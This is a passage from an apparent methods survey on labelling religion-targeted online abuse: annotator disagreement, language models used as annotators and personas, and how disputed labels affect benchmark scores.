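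A single score can also combine two different attitudes. One published example of counter-speech says that the chance of a Muslim shooting someone in America is "almost nil" and then blames gun deaths on the "christian USA". The comment defends Muslims and criticizes Christians, and one number can't represent both. Users would have to check the separate target-group labels, on which annotators agreed comparatively well when the target was religion.

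### Whether a corpus should have one answer

Perspectivism is the view that annotators can legitimately label subjective material differently, and that a corpus should keep their differing labels. Its supporters object to majority voting because it treats the minority's labels as mistakes. If the outvoted annotators come mostly from one community, the final labels will systematically leave out that community's judgement.

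Prabhakaran and colleagues compared individual annotators' labels with the majority labels. In a sentiment dataset, about a third of the 1,481 annotators agreed very poorly with the majority. Average agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The gap is real but modest, and it concerns sentiment rather than hate speech. They found no significant difference by gender or politics. They recommend that corpora release every annotator's labels, with information about the annotators' backgrounds when this can be done responsibly.

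The main reply is that a moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, and a court has to reach a verdict, so neither can act on the finding that two thirds of annotators were offended. People whose posts are judged are also entitled to the same rule as everyone else, whatever the annotator's religion. A team building a detector to enforce such a rule therefore needs prescriptive labels.

Perspectivists can answer that somebody's point of view shaped the rule itself. Wang and colleagues argue something similar and urge researchers to document their value judgements even when they use strict guidelines. This is a good reason to be open about who wrote the rule, but someone still has to make a decision.

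The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because a team can publish every vote alongside a final label. Users can combine the votes into a single label, but they can't recover the votes from a label alone. If annotators were asked whether they personally found a post hateful, however, their answers can't establish whether it breaks a platform's policy, no matter how they are counted. So the team has to decide which question to ask before it collects any labels.

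It also matters how much annotators' perspectives differ. In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026) analysed 44,813 annotations of comments about people of colour from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They found that white annotators and annotators of colour responded slightly differently to the content of comments, which they describe as a small deviation from a largely shared standard. The difference explained only about 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for what the two groups had in common. The analysis did not cover religion, and a small average difference can still matter greatly for particular posts, as HS-Brexit suggests. But the result is a reason to measure group differences before designing a corpus around them.

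### One split vote under each method

Suppose three annotators label an invented reply: "Oh good, another mosque. Just what this town needed." Two Muslim annotators call it abusive and a Christian annotator doesn't. There are two possible explanations:

- **Missing context:** The Christian annotator opened the thread and saw that the writer had campaigned for a new mosque because the old one was overcrowded. The other two saw only the reply and took it as sarcasm.
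- **Different threshold:** The thread has been deleted. All three read the reply as a sneer at Muslims, but the Christian annotator thinks it is too mild to count as abuse.

The adjudicator in this example reads the thread if there is one and counts mild sneers as abuse. For the severity scale, the example uses a single yes-or-no question and annotator severities estimated from other posts: −1 for each Muslim annotator and 1 for the Christian annotator.

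| Method | Result if context was missing | Result if thresholds differ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Abusive | Abusive |
| Adjudication | Not abusive | Abusive |
| Discussion, dropping posts still in dispute | Not abusive | Dropped if nobody gives way |
| Discarding every disputed post | No label | No label |
| Soft label | 0.67 abusive | 0.67 abusive |
| Separate labels for each group | Muslim: abusive; Christian: not abusive | Muslim: abusive; Christian: not abusive |
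| Severity scale | 0.48 | 0.48 |

This panel as a whole flags posts more readily than average annotators do, so the post's score on the severity scale is slightly lower than the 0.69 that three average annotators would have produced. An average annotator would call the post abusive about 62% of the time.

Only adjudication and discussion give different results for the two explanations, because the other methods use only the votes. When annotators lacked context, majority voting labels a friendly message abusive. The soft label records doubt that would disappear if everyone read the thread, and the separate labels make the missing context look like a difference between Muslims and Christians.

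If the annotators' thresholds differ, the soft label and the separate labels preserve a real disagreement, but three people are too few to show whether it is related to religion. The adjudicator's decision is the most useful for a moderator, provided the team adds the rule on mild sneers to the guidelines and applies it to similar posts about churches and synagogues.

The team should therefore show all three annotators the thread and ask them to vote again before choosing a method. If missing context was the only problem, the new vote will be unanimous. If the annotators still disagree, the team can publish their votes, the final label and a short note on the cause.

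## Using language models as annotators

A language model can label posts for a small fraction of what human annotators cost, and a team can rerun it on the whole corpus whenever the guidelines change. Recent models are good enough to produce training labels for at least some kinds of hate speech. But they are a poor source of gold labels, because they tend to flag too many posts and often lack context that human annotators had. Telling a model to answer as a Muslim or a Christian doesn't reliably reproduce the way Muslims and Christians disagree.

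### Turning guidelines into a prompt

Researchers put their annotation guidelines into a prompt, run the model on every post, and have people label a sample for comparison. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (Wiedemann and Wehrend, 2026) prompted the model with a codebook of 26 categories of antisemitism, each with a definition, distinguishing features, and positive and negative examples. The model received posts in batches of ten and returned labels with a written reason for each. When Wiedemann and Wehrend noticed a common error, they mostly dealt with it by adding negative examples.

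Written guidelines often leave out things that experienced annotators know. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort incidents recorded by AMCHA, a group that monitors American campuses, into antisemitic "expression" and "targeting" of Jewish students and staff. When both apply, AMCHA records only "targeting", and it classifies swastika graffiti that way. The prompt didn't include this rule, and GPT-4o labelled a swastika on a fence post as "expression". A new human annotator with the same instructions would probably have done the same.

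Models also sometimes fail to return a usable label. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025), one model, Gemma 3 12B, refused, hedged or ran out of space on about 15% of posts. A team that drops such posts should report how many, since they may well be the hard ones.

The people who check the labels shouldn't see the model's answers first, because a plausible answer is easy to accept. *From Triage to Impact* (2026), a Persian hate-speech benchmark labelled by Google's Gemini, hid the model's labels from its two human annotators and told them not to use AI tools. A team should also test different wordings of the prompt, as *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) did with 17 models, because a model whose labels change with the wording isn't applying the guidelines reliably.

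### Three studies of antisemitism

Patel and colleagues ran eight open models on 11,315 tweets that Jikeli's group had labelled under the IHRA definition. They compared prompts with no definition, the definition alone, and the definition plus its examples. They also wrote a five-step prompt that included checks for sarcasm, quotation and whether the tweet's author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.

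Llama 3.1 70B achieved the best F1, 0.66, with the five-step prompt and a majority vote over 30 runs. The same method reached 0.73 on the 2023 release of the corpus. The model's score is respectable, since two of Jikeli's trained annotators would have had an F1 of about 0.72 against each other before discussion, judging by their kappa of 0.66.

Including the IHRA definition in the prompt made surprisingly little difference. Adding it without its examples left most models unchanged or slightly worse, and adding the examples helped most models but hurt two. Most models may have improved when Patel and colleagues removed the instruction to compare the post with the definition. One explanation is that many models had already learned the IHRA text, since five of the eight referred to it when asked to define antisemitism. Another, less reassuring, is that models rely on a general idea of antisemitism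 whatever the prompt contains. A corpus builder using a newer definition, such as the British government's, should test whether models follow it by reversing one rule in the prompt and checking whether the affected labels change.

Halevy and colleagues found a larger effect with GPT-4o. They classified reports of incidents rather than abusive posts, and left out categories about Israel so that every case would be classified the same way under the IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration. Definitions raised the F1 score for types of antisemitic rhetoric from 56% to 67%. For actions such as assault or vandalism, definitions didn't help, but labelled examples raised the F1 score from 56% to 66%. A plausible reason is that a term like "genocidal expression" needs more explanation than "assault".

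GPT-4o recognised about 94% of AMCHA's incidents as antisemitic and flagged none of the invented reports of harmless events, such as a Passover seder or a Jewish folk dance class. It did much worse on 224 real articles from campus newspapers, where it found 10 of the 19 that described an antisemitic incident and wrongly flagged 27 others, a precision of 27%. The invented events were too easy a test. Most of the real articles had been found with keywords about Jews, Israel, Palestine or Gaza, so the harmless ones were much closer in subject to antisemitic incidents than a dance class is.

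Wiedemann and Wehrend used models to label 125,718 German posts from Facebook and Telegram, covering three months before and after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. An expert who had nearly completed a master's degree in antisemitism research first labelled 803 posts as a test set. A second, non-expert coder labelled half of them and agreed with the expert at a kappa of 0.715. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, reached an F1 of 0.83.

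| Study | Test material | Share antisemitic | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 11,315 English tweets | 17% | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 |
| Wiedemann and Wehrend | 803 German posts | about 36% | Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 |
| Halevy and colleagues | 224 campus news articles | 8.5% | GPT-4o | 0.36 |

The published scores imply that 36% of the sample was antisemitic. This share is high because the researchers used models to find extra examples of rare categories. If Gemma made errors at the same rates on a sample that was 17% antisemitic, its F1 would be about 0.74, so the sample's composition may account for much of Gemma's lead over Llama.

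A faster model, gpt-oss 120B, annotated the full collection and flagged 1,028 Facebook posts (under 2%) and 10,726 Telegram posts (16%). Its precision was 0.74 on the test set, but it could be higher or lower on Facebook. The test posts were harder than ordinary Facebook posts, which lowers precision, and contained far more antisemitism, which raises it. Checking a random sample of the flagged Facebook posts would take little work and show what share of them are correctly flagged.

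Also giving models the name of the account that posted the text raised the F1 of Qwen 3 32B from 0.77 to 0.81, but made little difference to the newest models, which seem to recognise reporting from the text. A newspaper such as the *Jüdische Allgemeine* often reports antisemitic incidents, and a model that recognises the name is less likely to mistake the report for abuse. However, a model given the name may also judge a post by its author's reputation.

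### Other religions

The evidence for other religions is thinner. *HP-BERT* (2025) used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to help label 8,000 tweets for hostility to Hindus during the Covid-19 pandemic, and reports 91.7% agreement with manual labelling. This figure isn't corrected for chance agreement. The corresponding kappa would be about 0.83 if half the tweets were hostile, but only 0.13 if 5% were. The paper's kappa of 0.87 measures agreement between two people, so it doesn't validate the model.

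In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), people and the model OLMo 2 32B rated about 460 replies to anti-Muslim posts. Agreement between the people and the model was 0.01 on whether a reply was relevant and 0.06 on whether it was suitable. These figures are a good reason to have a person check any replies the model chooses for a counter-speech corpus. They don't show that the model would fail at detecting abuse, because suitability is a vaguer idea than abuse.

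None of these studies reports how well a model labels abuse of Christians. Results for antisemitism may not apply, because the doctrines, insults and political disputes are different.

### Why consistency is not validity

A model can apply the same reading of a definition to a million posts, which makes its labels consistent. Those labels can still be wrong or rest on a reading that many people reject, and a majority vote over 30 runs doesn't correct a systematic misreading.

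Adding more models may not help either. Patel and colleagues examined 260 tweets on which all eight models gave the same answer but the gold label was different. The largest groups involved offensive language or stereotypes (28%), quotations or news reports (25%) and opinions (21%). Models also flagged tweets in which "likes" was misspelled as an antisemitic slur, and one about the baseball player Kiké Hernández. Not every mismatch is a model error, though. Jikeli's annotators could open links, images and threads, while the models received only text, and Patel and colleagues agreed with the models' answer that some tweets couldn't be labelled without more context.

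The German study shows how a definition can become narrower or broader when it is turned into a prompt. Wiedemann and Wehrend chose the IHRA definition over the Jerusalem Declaration because the Declaration depends heavily on context and the speaker's intent, which text data usually don't show. This is a fair concern, but IHRA also tells readers to consider the overall context. The codebook makes labelling practical largely by deciding contested cases in advance, and some of its categories go beyond IHRA's own examples. The table compares several of these categories with the Declaration.

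| Category in the German codebook | Kappa between coders | F1 of gpt-oss 120B | Jerusalem Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to boycott Israel | 0.55 | 0.81 | Not antisemitic in itself |
| Describing Israel as a colonial project | 0.75 | 0.79 | Not antisemitic in itself |
| Comparing Israel with apartheid | 0.75 | 0.75 | Not antisemitic in itself |
| Jewish power and conspiracy | 0.58 | 0.74 | Antisemitic |
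| Blood libel or child murder | 0.57 | 0.38 | Not named, but linking Jews with evil is antisemitic |
| Jews or Israel as inherently evil | 0.38 | 0.37 | Antisemitic |

The model scored highest on three categories that the Declaration doesn't consider antisemitic in themselves. This is probably because words such as "boycott" and "apartheid" make them easy to recognise, whereas a claim that Jews are evil can take many forms. Most of the categories have only 10 to 31 examples, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, a team that kept only the labels a model applies well would get a corpus weighted towards the most disputed speech about Israel.

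Another category, accusing Israel of genocide, was the most common one on Facebook after the attacks, and the two coders agreed closely on it (0.82). Wiedemann and Wehrend acknowledge that more and more observers think the criteria for genocide have been met in Gaza, but argue that this was probably not yet true in the months they studied. A reader who disagrees will reject the labels, however accurately the model reproduces them.

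Patel and colleagues, who also use the IHRA definition, treat the tweet "Weapons made in Israel are used for genocide" as criticism of Israel, so they count all eight models as wrong for flagging it. Under the German codebook, flagging it might have been correct, though this is unclear because the tweet doesn't specify who used the weapons.

Language models make it easier to measure how much labels depend on the definition of religious abuse. A team can have a model label the same posts under two definitions and publish both sets of labels, which would be expensive with human annotators. The team first has to check that the model follows each definition.

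### Asking a model to answer as a Muslim or a Christian

Some researchers have tried to reproduce human disagreement by giving the model a persona, such as "a Muslim woman aged 30". Giorgi and colleagues tested this at scale. For each human label in their dataset, they gave a small open model called Solar the annotator's characteristics and asked it to label the same post. They then compared groups of personas in the same way as groups of people.

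Among human annotators, 900 of the 1,950 combinations of annotator and target group (46%) showed a significant difference, compared with 65 (3.3%) among the language-model personas. Both sets had the same number of labels, so sample size can't explain the gap. In 36 combinations, both people and personas showed a difference, but its direction and strength were uncorrelated (r = −0.105). Three other small models gave similar results. A "Christian" persona strongly under-reported hate against bisexual people, and a researcher who took this as a finding about Christians would be describing the model's stereotype of them.

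In a similar but seriously flawed test, *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) relabelled HS-Brexit, the best-known corpus for studying Muslim annotators, using Llama 2 13B and six personas, including a male Muslim migrant and a native English man. The personas agreed with one another far more than the original annotators had, with an alpha between 0.58 and 0.81 compared with 0.35. The male Muslim migrant persona's labels most resembled those of two annotators in the Western control group.

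The prompt used by Sarumi and colleagues asked whether each tweet expressed hate "towards Brexit", while the human annotators had judged hate speech in tweets about immigrants and Muslims. Sarumi and colleagues argue that their findings about personas still hold within the experiment, but the comparison with the human annotators is much weaker because the model and the annotators answered different questions. The lower alphas also came from a setting that makes the model's output more random, so the added disagreement does not represent different points of view.

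In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) used newer models on 500 posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Personas that differed only in religion agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.86 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.83 for Mistral Medium and 0.63 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen's lower figure may reflect unstable labels rather than religious perspectives, because its personas agreed even less when they differed only in education (0.52). The researchers had excluded posts on which three human annotators gave three different labels, where personas would have had the most room to disagree.

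All three models rated posts as more hateful than human annotators had, with or without a persona. The atheist persona was among those that over-flagged less, and atheists also flagged less in Giorgi and colleagues' human data. This slightly supports using personas, but the data didn't include the annotators' religion, so Yang and colleagues couldn't test whether the "Muslim" persona labels posts as Muslims do.

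Models may predict a person's ratings better from a short persona than from a full one. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested how well five small models predicted how toxic individual people had found a text. Four of the models did best with one to three of the person's characteristics in the prompt, and none did best with all eight. Gemma 3 12B did best when told only how important religion was to the person. The gains were modest, with the highest kappa at 0.32, up from 0.28 without a persona. Each model's best result was also picked from 255 combinations of characteristics, and with that many, some would look good by luck.

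The largest model in any of these tests had about 120 billion parameters, and leading models of late 2026 may imitate groups better. A corpus builder who wants to rely on these models would need labels from real members of the group to check the models' labels, and for a small corpus the human labels might be enough on their own.

### Hostility to a group or criticism of a policy

The most useful comparison of human and model labels concerns immigration, but it involves a distinction much like the one between believers and their religion. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties. Annotators had to separate hostility to immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. In a pilot with a single question, agreement was very low (a kappa of 0.175), so the team split the task in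 two:

1. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy?
2. Does it portray these groups negatively, through hostility, stereotypes, deportation rhetoric or blame for social and economic problems?

A comment counted as hostile only if the annotator answered yes to both questions. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments, with agreement (alpha) of 0.43 to 0.49. GPT-5.2 answered the same questions for all 25,974 comments about immigration. The researchers then trained small detectors on each set of labels and tested them against the crowd's majority vote on comments that several people had labelled.

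| Training labels | Cost | Macro-F1, ModernGBERT | Macro-F1, german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.718 |

The large set of model labels produced a better detector than the human labels for every detector type except german-bert, three of the four. This is strong evidence that model labels can be good value for training. However, the human labels were at a disadvantage because only one crowd worker had labelled each training comment, and extra votes would have raised the cost further.

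The same study contains a good argument against releasing such labels as gold, since the crowd confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 labelled hostile. A detector can learn a useful pattern from many imperfect labels, but a user who looks up a single post needs its label to be right.

Splitting the question also changed which comments GPT-5.2 flagged. With a single question, it labelled comments about Islam and "Islamization" hostile 21 percentage points more often than people did. With two questions, it labelled them hostile about 3 points less often than people did. Hakimi and colleagues think the single question let the model treat any negative comment that mentioned immigration as hostile. For religion-targeted abuse, a team could ask first whether a post mentions Islam or Muslims, and then whether it attacks Muslims as a group. The TikTok result makes this worth trying but doesn't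 prove it would work, because the questions were about immigrants and didn't require the model to separate Muslims from Islam.

The models' labels for comments about border control did not improve. GPT-5.2 flagged these comments at a rate 49 percentage points higher than people did, and the gap was larger for the other model, Qwen3.5. Hakimi and colleagues attribute this to the combination of border vocabulary and a negative tone. Alternatively, the models may have taken the words "deportation rhetoric" in the instructions more literally than the crowd workers did. If so, a clearer rule might help both.

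### What to delegate

Corpus builders can reasonably use a model to find posts about a religion, label a large training set, and relabel everything when the guidelines change. But people should label the whole test set, without seeing the model's answers. Otherwise detectors will score higher for copying the model's mistakes.

Some posts in the training set should go to people as well:

- quotations and news reports in which the writer's attitude is unclear;
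- posts that depend on a thread, link or image that the model can't see;
- posts whose label changes under another definition the team considers reasonable;
- any topic on which a pilot shows that the model flags far more or far less than people do.

According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), earlier evaluations found that language models do well on posts where annotators are unanimous but worse on disputed posts, which the models tend to label offensive. A team that wants to know how Muslims and non-Muslims differ over the disputed posts has to ask people from both groups.

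Sending people only the posts on which a detector is unsure is risky, because they would not see the errors it makes with high confidence. In the TikTok study, detectors trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more than 90% confident in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for detectors trained on human labels.

People also need to check posts that the model didn't flag, and this takes a larger sample than many teams would expect. Suppose a model flags 2,000 of 50,000 posts, and 1,600 of the flags are right. The team then reads 500 random posts from the other 48,000 and finds five abusive ones. The best estimate is that the model missed 480 abusive posts and found 77% of the abuse. But with only five abusive posts in the sample, the true share of unflagged posts that are abusive could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. The model may have found as much as 91% of the abuse or as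 little as 59%. Reading 2,000 unflagged posts instead of 500 would roughly halve that uncertainty.

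## Reading benchmark scores when the labels are disputed

A detector can lose points on a benchmark because it labels a post wrongly, or because its label matches the outvoted annotator's on a post that people read differently. A published score counts both as errors, so readers can't interpret it without knowing how many test posts were disputed. Scores for religion-targeted abuse are also hard to interpret because the test set often contains very few posts about any one religion.

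### The highest agreement a detector can reach

Suppose three annotators label every post in a test set and split two to one on a share *d* of them. A detector that always gives the majority label agrees with all three annotators on the unanimous posts and with two of the three on the others. Its chance of agreeing with one of the three picked at random is

$$(1-d) \times 1 + d \times \frac{2}{3} = 1 - \frac{d}{3}$$

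No detector that gives one label per post can do better, because any other label would match fewer votes.

The ceiling can be calculated for *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), an English benchmark of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three crowd workers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports disagreement on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts, so the ceiling is about 84%.

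The formula assumes that no post received three different labels. Mathew and colleagues found 919 posts that did and left them out of their analysis. The training set is almost exactly 80% of the remaining 19,229 posts, so it evidently excludes the 919 too. If they were included, the ceiling for the whole corpus would be about 81%, since any label matches only one of the three votes on each.

A detector could match every gold label in HateXplain, and so score 100% on accuracy as papers usually report it, while agreeing with 84% of the individual votes. A fourth person, whose vote didn't help decide the majority, would probably disagree with the detector more often than the original annotators did.

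Researchers also often mistake the agreement between annotators for the upper limit on a detector's score. A randomly chosen pair of the three HateXplain annotators agrees on 1 − 2*d*/3 of the posts, or about 68%, well below 84%. In simulations from *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022), a simple model agreed with two noisy annotators at an average F1 of 0.67, while the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.58. The model had learned what the annotators had in common and didn't reproduce their random variation. A detector that scores above the agreement between annotators therefore hasn't necessarily solved the task, and its score doesn't indicate an error in the evaluation.

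A ceiling calculated over all posts looks high when hate is rare, because most posts are harmless and nobody disputes them. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a collection of 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority of coders labelled 5% of the tweets as hate speech, but the coders unanimously gave that label to only 1.3%. If each tweet had three coders, a detector that flagged exactly that 5% would match a randomly chosen coder on only about 75% of its flags.

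### Accuracy on agreed and disputed posts

Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of the language model BERT on HateXplain. One was trained on the majority labels and another on soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and its prediction was the average of these outputs. The researchers scored all three versions against the majority labels of 1,892 test posts.

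| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Disputed posts with the gold label "hate speech" | 74.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Disputed posts with the gold label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on hate/offensive disputes | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

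The first version was 22 points less accurate on disputed posts than on unanimous ones. Soft labels left the gap unchanged, and separate outputs widened it to 28 points. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't solve the problem and that teams have to change how they collect labels, for instance by using a graduated scale of harm.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Scoring against the majority label gives a model no credit for predicting that annotators would split, which is what soft labels are meant to teach. Averaging 106 outputs also merges the separate opinions again, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment shows only that these methods didn't help BERT predict the majority label when annotators disagreed.

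The first model looks better when compared with individual annotators. On disputed posts, it matched the majority 58% of the time and apparently matched the outvoted annotator another 29% of the time. (The paper's text says that roughly 70% of these predictions match the majority, which conflicts with its own accuracy figures.) Over all the test posts, the model therefore agrees with a randomly chosen annotator about 64% of the time, only slightly less than the 67% at which two annotators agree with each other. However, disputed labels can't excuse its errors on unanimous posts. It got a fifth of those posts wrong, which accounts for about a third of its total errors.

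### Where the annotators disagreed

Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) were split between "hate speech" and "offensive", with nobody choosing "normal". If disputes were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels, the share would be a third. Posts with the gold label "offensive" were disputed most often (67.9%, compared with 50.5% for "hate speech" and 35.5% for "normal"), though one would expect this of a category that lies between the other two.

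The other 545 disputes deserve at least as much attention, because in each of them at least one annotator thought the post was normal. A user who only wants to know whether a post is abusive can merge "hate speech" with "offensive", which removes the 405 disputes and raises the ceiling on the test set from about 84% to 91%. More than a quarter of the test posts would still be disputed.

Muhumuza and colleagues also tested whether careless reading caused the hate/offensive disputes. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that justified a label of hate speech or offensive. For each pair of annotators, the researchers divided the number of words that both had highlighted by the number that at least one had. Among pairs who chose different labels, 73.1% had an overlap of at least 0.3, and 58.2% had an overlap of at least 0.5. Some of these pairs had highlighted exactly the same words.

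This is decent evidence against carelessness, since people who misread a post would presumably highlight different parts of it. But an overlap of 0.3 is not very high, since two annotators who each highlight six words reach 0.33 by sharing only three. Even inattentive readers would notice a slur, so they could highlight the same word. Mathew and colleagues also say they could not always get the person who labelled a post to highlight it, so some highlights may explain somebody else's label.

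The study doesn't show whether different backgrounds produced the different thresholds, because HateXplain has no demographic information about its annotators. It also covers only BERT models, but newer models have the same weakness. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga tested models on Arabic YouTube comments that three people had each labelled for sexism. Fine-tuned Arabic models and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Terra were wrong on 30% to 45% of the disputed comments and 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones.

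### The missing results by religion

Muhumuza and colleagues don't split their results by religion, so we can't tell whether the 22-point gap is larger for posts about Muslims than for posts about Jews. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on the same corpus but doesn't split its results by religion either.

The measures that Mathew and colleagues define for individual communities come closest to showing how disputed labels affect the score for each religion. One tests whether a detector can separate abusive from normal posts that mention a community. Another tests whether it can separate normal posts that mention the community from abusive posts that don't. A detector that treats the word "Muslim" as a sign of abuse will do badly on the second measure. These measures are useful for any corpus about religion, but they merge hate speech with offensive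 posts and take the majority label as correct, so they can't show the effect of disputes.

They also cover only Islam and Judaism. Annotators could choose Christians, Hindus or Buddhists as targets, but none of these groups reached the 100 posts that Mathew and colleagues required for inclusion. In other corpora, the religions can't be separated. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) lists religion among its three largest target groups, but puts hate against Muslims and Christians in the same category.

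Researchers could calculate the missing figures for HateXplain because the corpus includes each annotator's labels and the targets. They would first have to count the disputed posts about each religion, since the test set may have too few for a reliable comparison.

### Comparing a decision with every annotator

Gordon and colleagues proposed a way to measure how many people would agree with a detector's decisions. They wanted to know why detectors of toxic comments did so well on tests while users kept complaining about them. Their method, the disagreement deconvolution, has three steps:

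1. Estimate how often annotators give a label that differs from their own usual answer. The best evidence is a set of posts that the same people labelled twice. Where there is none, the method estimates the rate from patterns in the labels.
2. Use that rate to remove the likely slips, leaving an estimate of each annotator's stable opinion.
3. Compare the detector's single decision on each post with all of those opinions instead of with one gold label.

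The Arabic sexism corpus can illustrate the first step because its annotators saw some comments twice, and they gave the same answer on 93.4% of them. If each label has a probability *f* of being a slip, two labels from the same person for the same comment differ with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). Setting this equal to 6.6% gives *f* ≈ 3.4%. At that rate, three people who really agreed would still give differing labels on about 10% of comments because of slips. These annotators differed on 34%, so most of their disagreement was probably stable, although slips may be more common on borderline comments than this calculation assumes.

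Gordon and colleagues applied the method to a set of toxic comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Detectors had reached 0.95 on ROC AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. After the adjustment, a hypothetical detector that reproduced every gold label scored only 0.73. The test had looked almost solved because the original scores did not account for how many people disagreed with the gold labels.

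This measure works well for a descriptive corpus but less well for a prescriptive one, because an annotator can misunderstand a rule in the same way every time. The method would treat that mistake as a stable opinion and penalise the detector for following the rule. Its results also apply only to the people who labelled the posts. If few of them were Muslim, a high score would be weak evidence that Muslims accept the detector's decisions.

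### Scoring predicted votes

Another option is to have the detector predict how the annotators voted. The Learning with Disagreements competitions score systems this way, and the 2023 edition included HS-Brexit, the corpus with a Muslim group of annotators and a control group. Leonardelli and colleagues ranked the 2023 entries by cross-entropy, which for a yes-or-no label is

$$CE = -\left[s \ln p + (1-s) \ln(1-p)\right]$$

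Here *s* is the share of annotators who called the post hateful, and *p* is the probability the detector gives to "hateful". Lower scores are better. For unordered labels, the 2025 edition replaced this measure with the Manhattan distance, 2|*s* − *p*|.

One of the HS-Brexit tweets complains that London "still has the muslim mayor" and says to get rid of him. Four of the six annotators called it hate speech, so *s* is 0.67. Three invented detectors would score as follows:

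| Predicted probability of hate | Matches the majority? | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Yes | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.99 | Yes | 1.54 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | No | 0.92 | 0.73 |

The overconfident detector comes second by Manhattan distance but last by cross-entropy, which penalizes near-certain predictions very heavily. Cross-entropy is also hard to interpret because a perfect prediction on a disputed post doesn't score zero. The best system on HS-Brexit in 2023 had a cross-entropy of 0.235. Annotators were unanimous on 69% of the corpus, and if the test set was similar, even a perfect system would have scored between 0.14 and 0.21. The winning result was therefore much closer to the best possible score than it looks.

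*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results. Fifteen teams predicted vote shares, individual annotators' votes or both on four datasets covering irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference, none of which concerned hate speech. Opt-ICL, a system that showed a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels, came first in both tasks.

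The irony dataset is probably the most relevant to religious abuse, because how people label a sneer often depends on whether it is ironic. Opt-ICL had a Manhattan distance of 0.42 on vote shares, compared with 0.52 for always giving the most common answer. On individual votes, it was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for the most common answer, and no other system was significantly better than that baseline. The annotators' own past labels helped Opt-ICL a great deal, but their demographic details made almost no difference. This suggests that a person's religion alone may not predict how they will label a post, though that would need testing on religious abuse. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new people.

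A moderator still has to remove a post or leave it up, so predicted votes would be most useful for identifying disputed posts to send to human reviewers. Current models identify them poorly. On the Arabic comments, the best model ranked a disputed comment above a unanimous one 67% of the time, compared with about 60% for a simple model based on word counts and 50% for guessing.

### When the ranking of detectors changes

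Dropping disputed posts from the HateXplain test set raises the accuracy of the first BERT model from 69% to 80% without any change to the model. The version with one output per annotator, which is last by a trivial margin on the full test set, moves to first, so a team that had discarded the disputed posts would have chosen the model that does worst on them.

The scoring rule can also change how detectors rank. Muscato and colleagues trained several BERT detectors on HateXplain and scored them against both the majority labels and the vote shares. The version with the highest macro-F1 on majority labels (0.699) ranked seventh of the nine versions with both scores on soft F1, the equivalent for vote shares, with 0.611. The version with the highest soft F1 (0.697) had a macro-F1 of 0.678. The nine-point gap in soft F1 is more convincing than the two-point gap in macro-F1, which could easily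 be chance because each result comes from a single training run and a test set of about 2,000 posts.

One disputed post in that study calls supporters of "illegal immigration and islamic culture refugees" idiots. Two annotators labeled it hate speech and one labeled it offensive, perhaps because the insult is aimed at liberals rather than the refugees. A detector trained on majority labels classified the post as hate speech, while one trained on soft labels classified it as offensive with a probability of 70%. Majority scoring counts the second detector's answer as completely wrong, even though one annotator chose the same label.

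A change of definition can have a much larger effect. Suppose a cautious detector and an eager one flag the following numbers of the Reddit comments that *Toward Inclusivity* sorted into three classes:

| | Cautious detector | Eager detector |
|---|---|---|
| Comments against Muslims flagged (of 362) | 290 | 326 |
| Criticisms of Islam flagged (of 659) | 66 | 461 |
| General comments flagged (of 979) | 20 | 49 |
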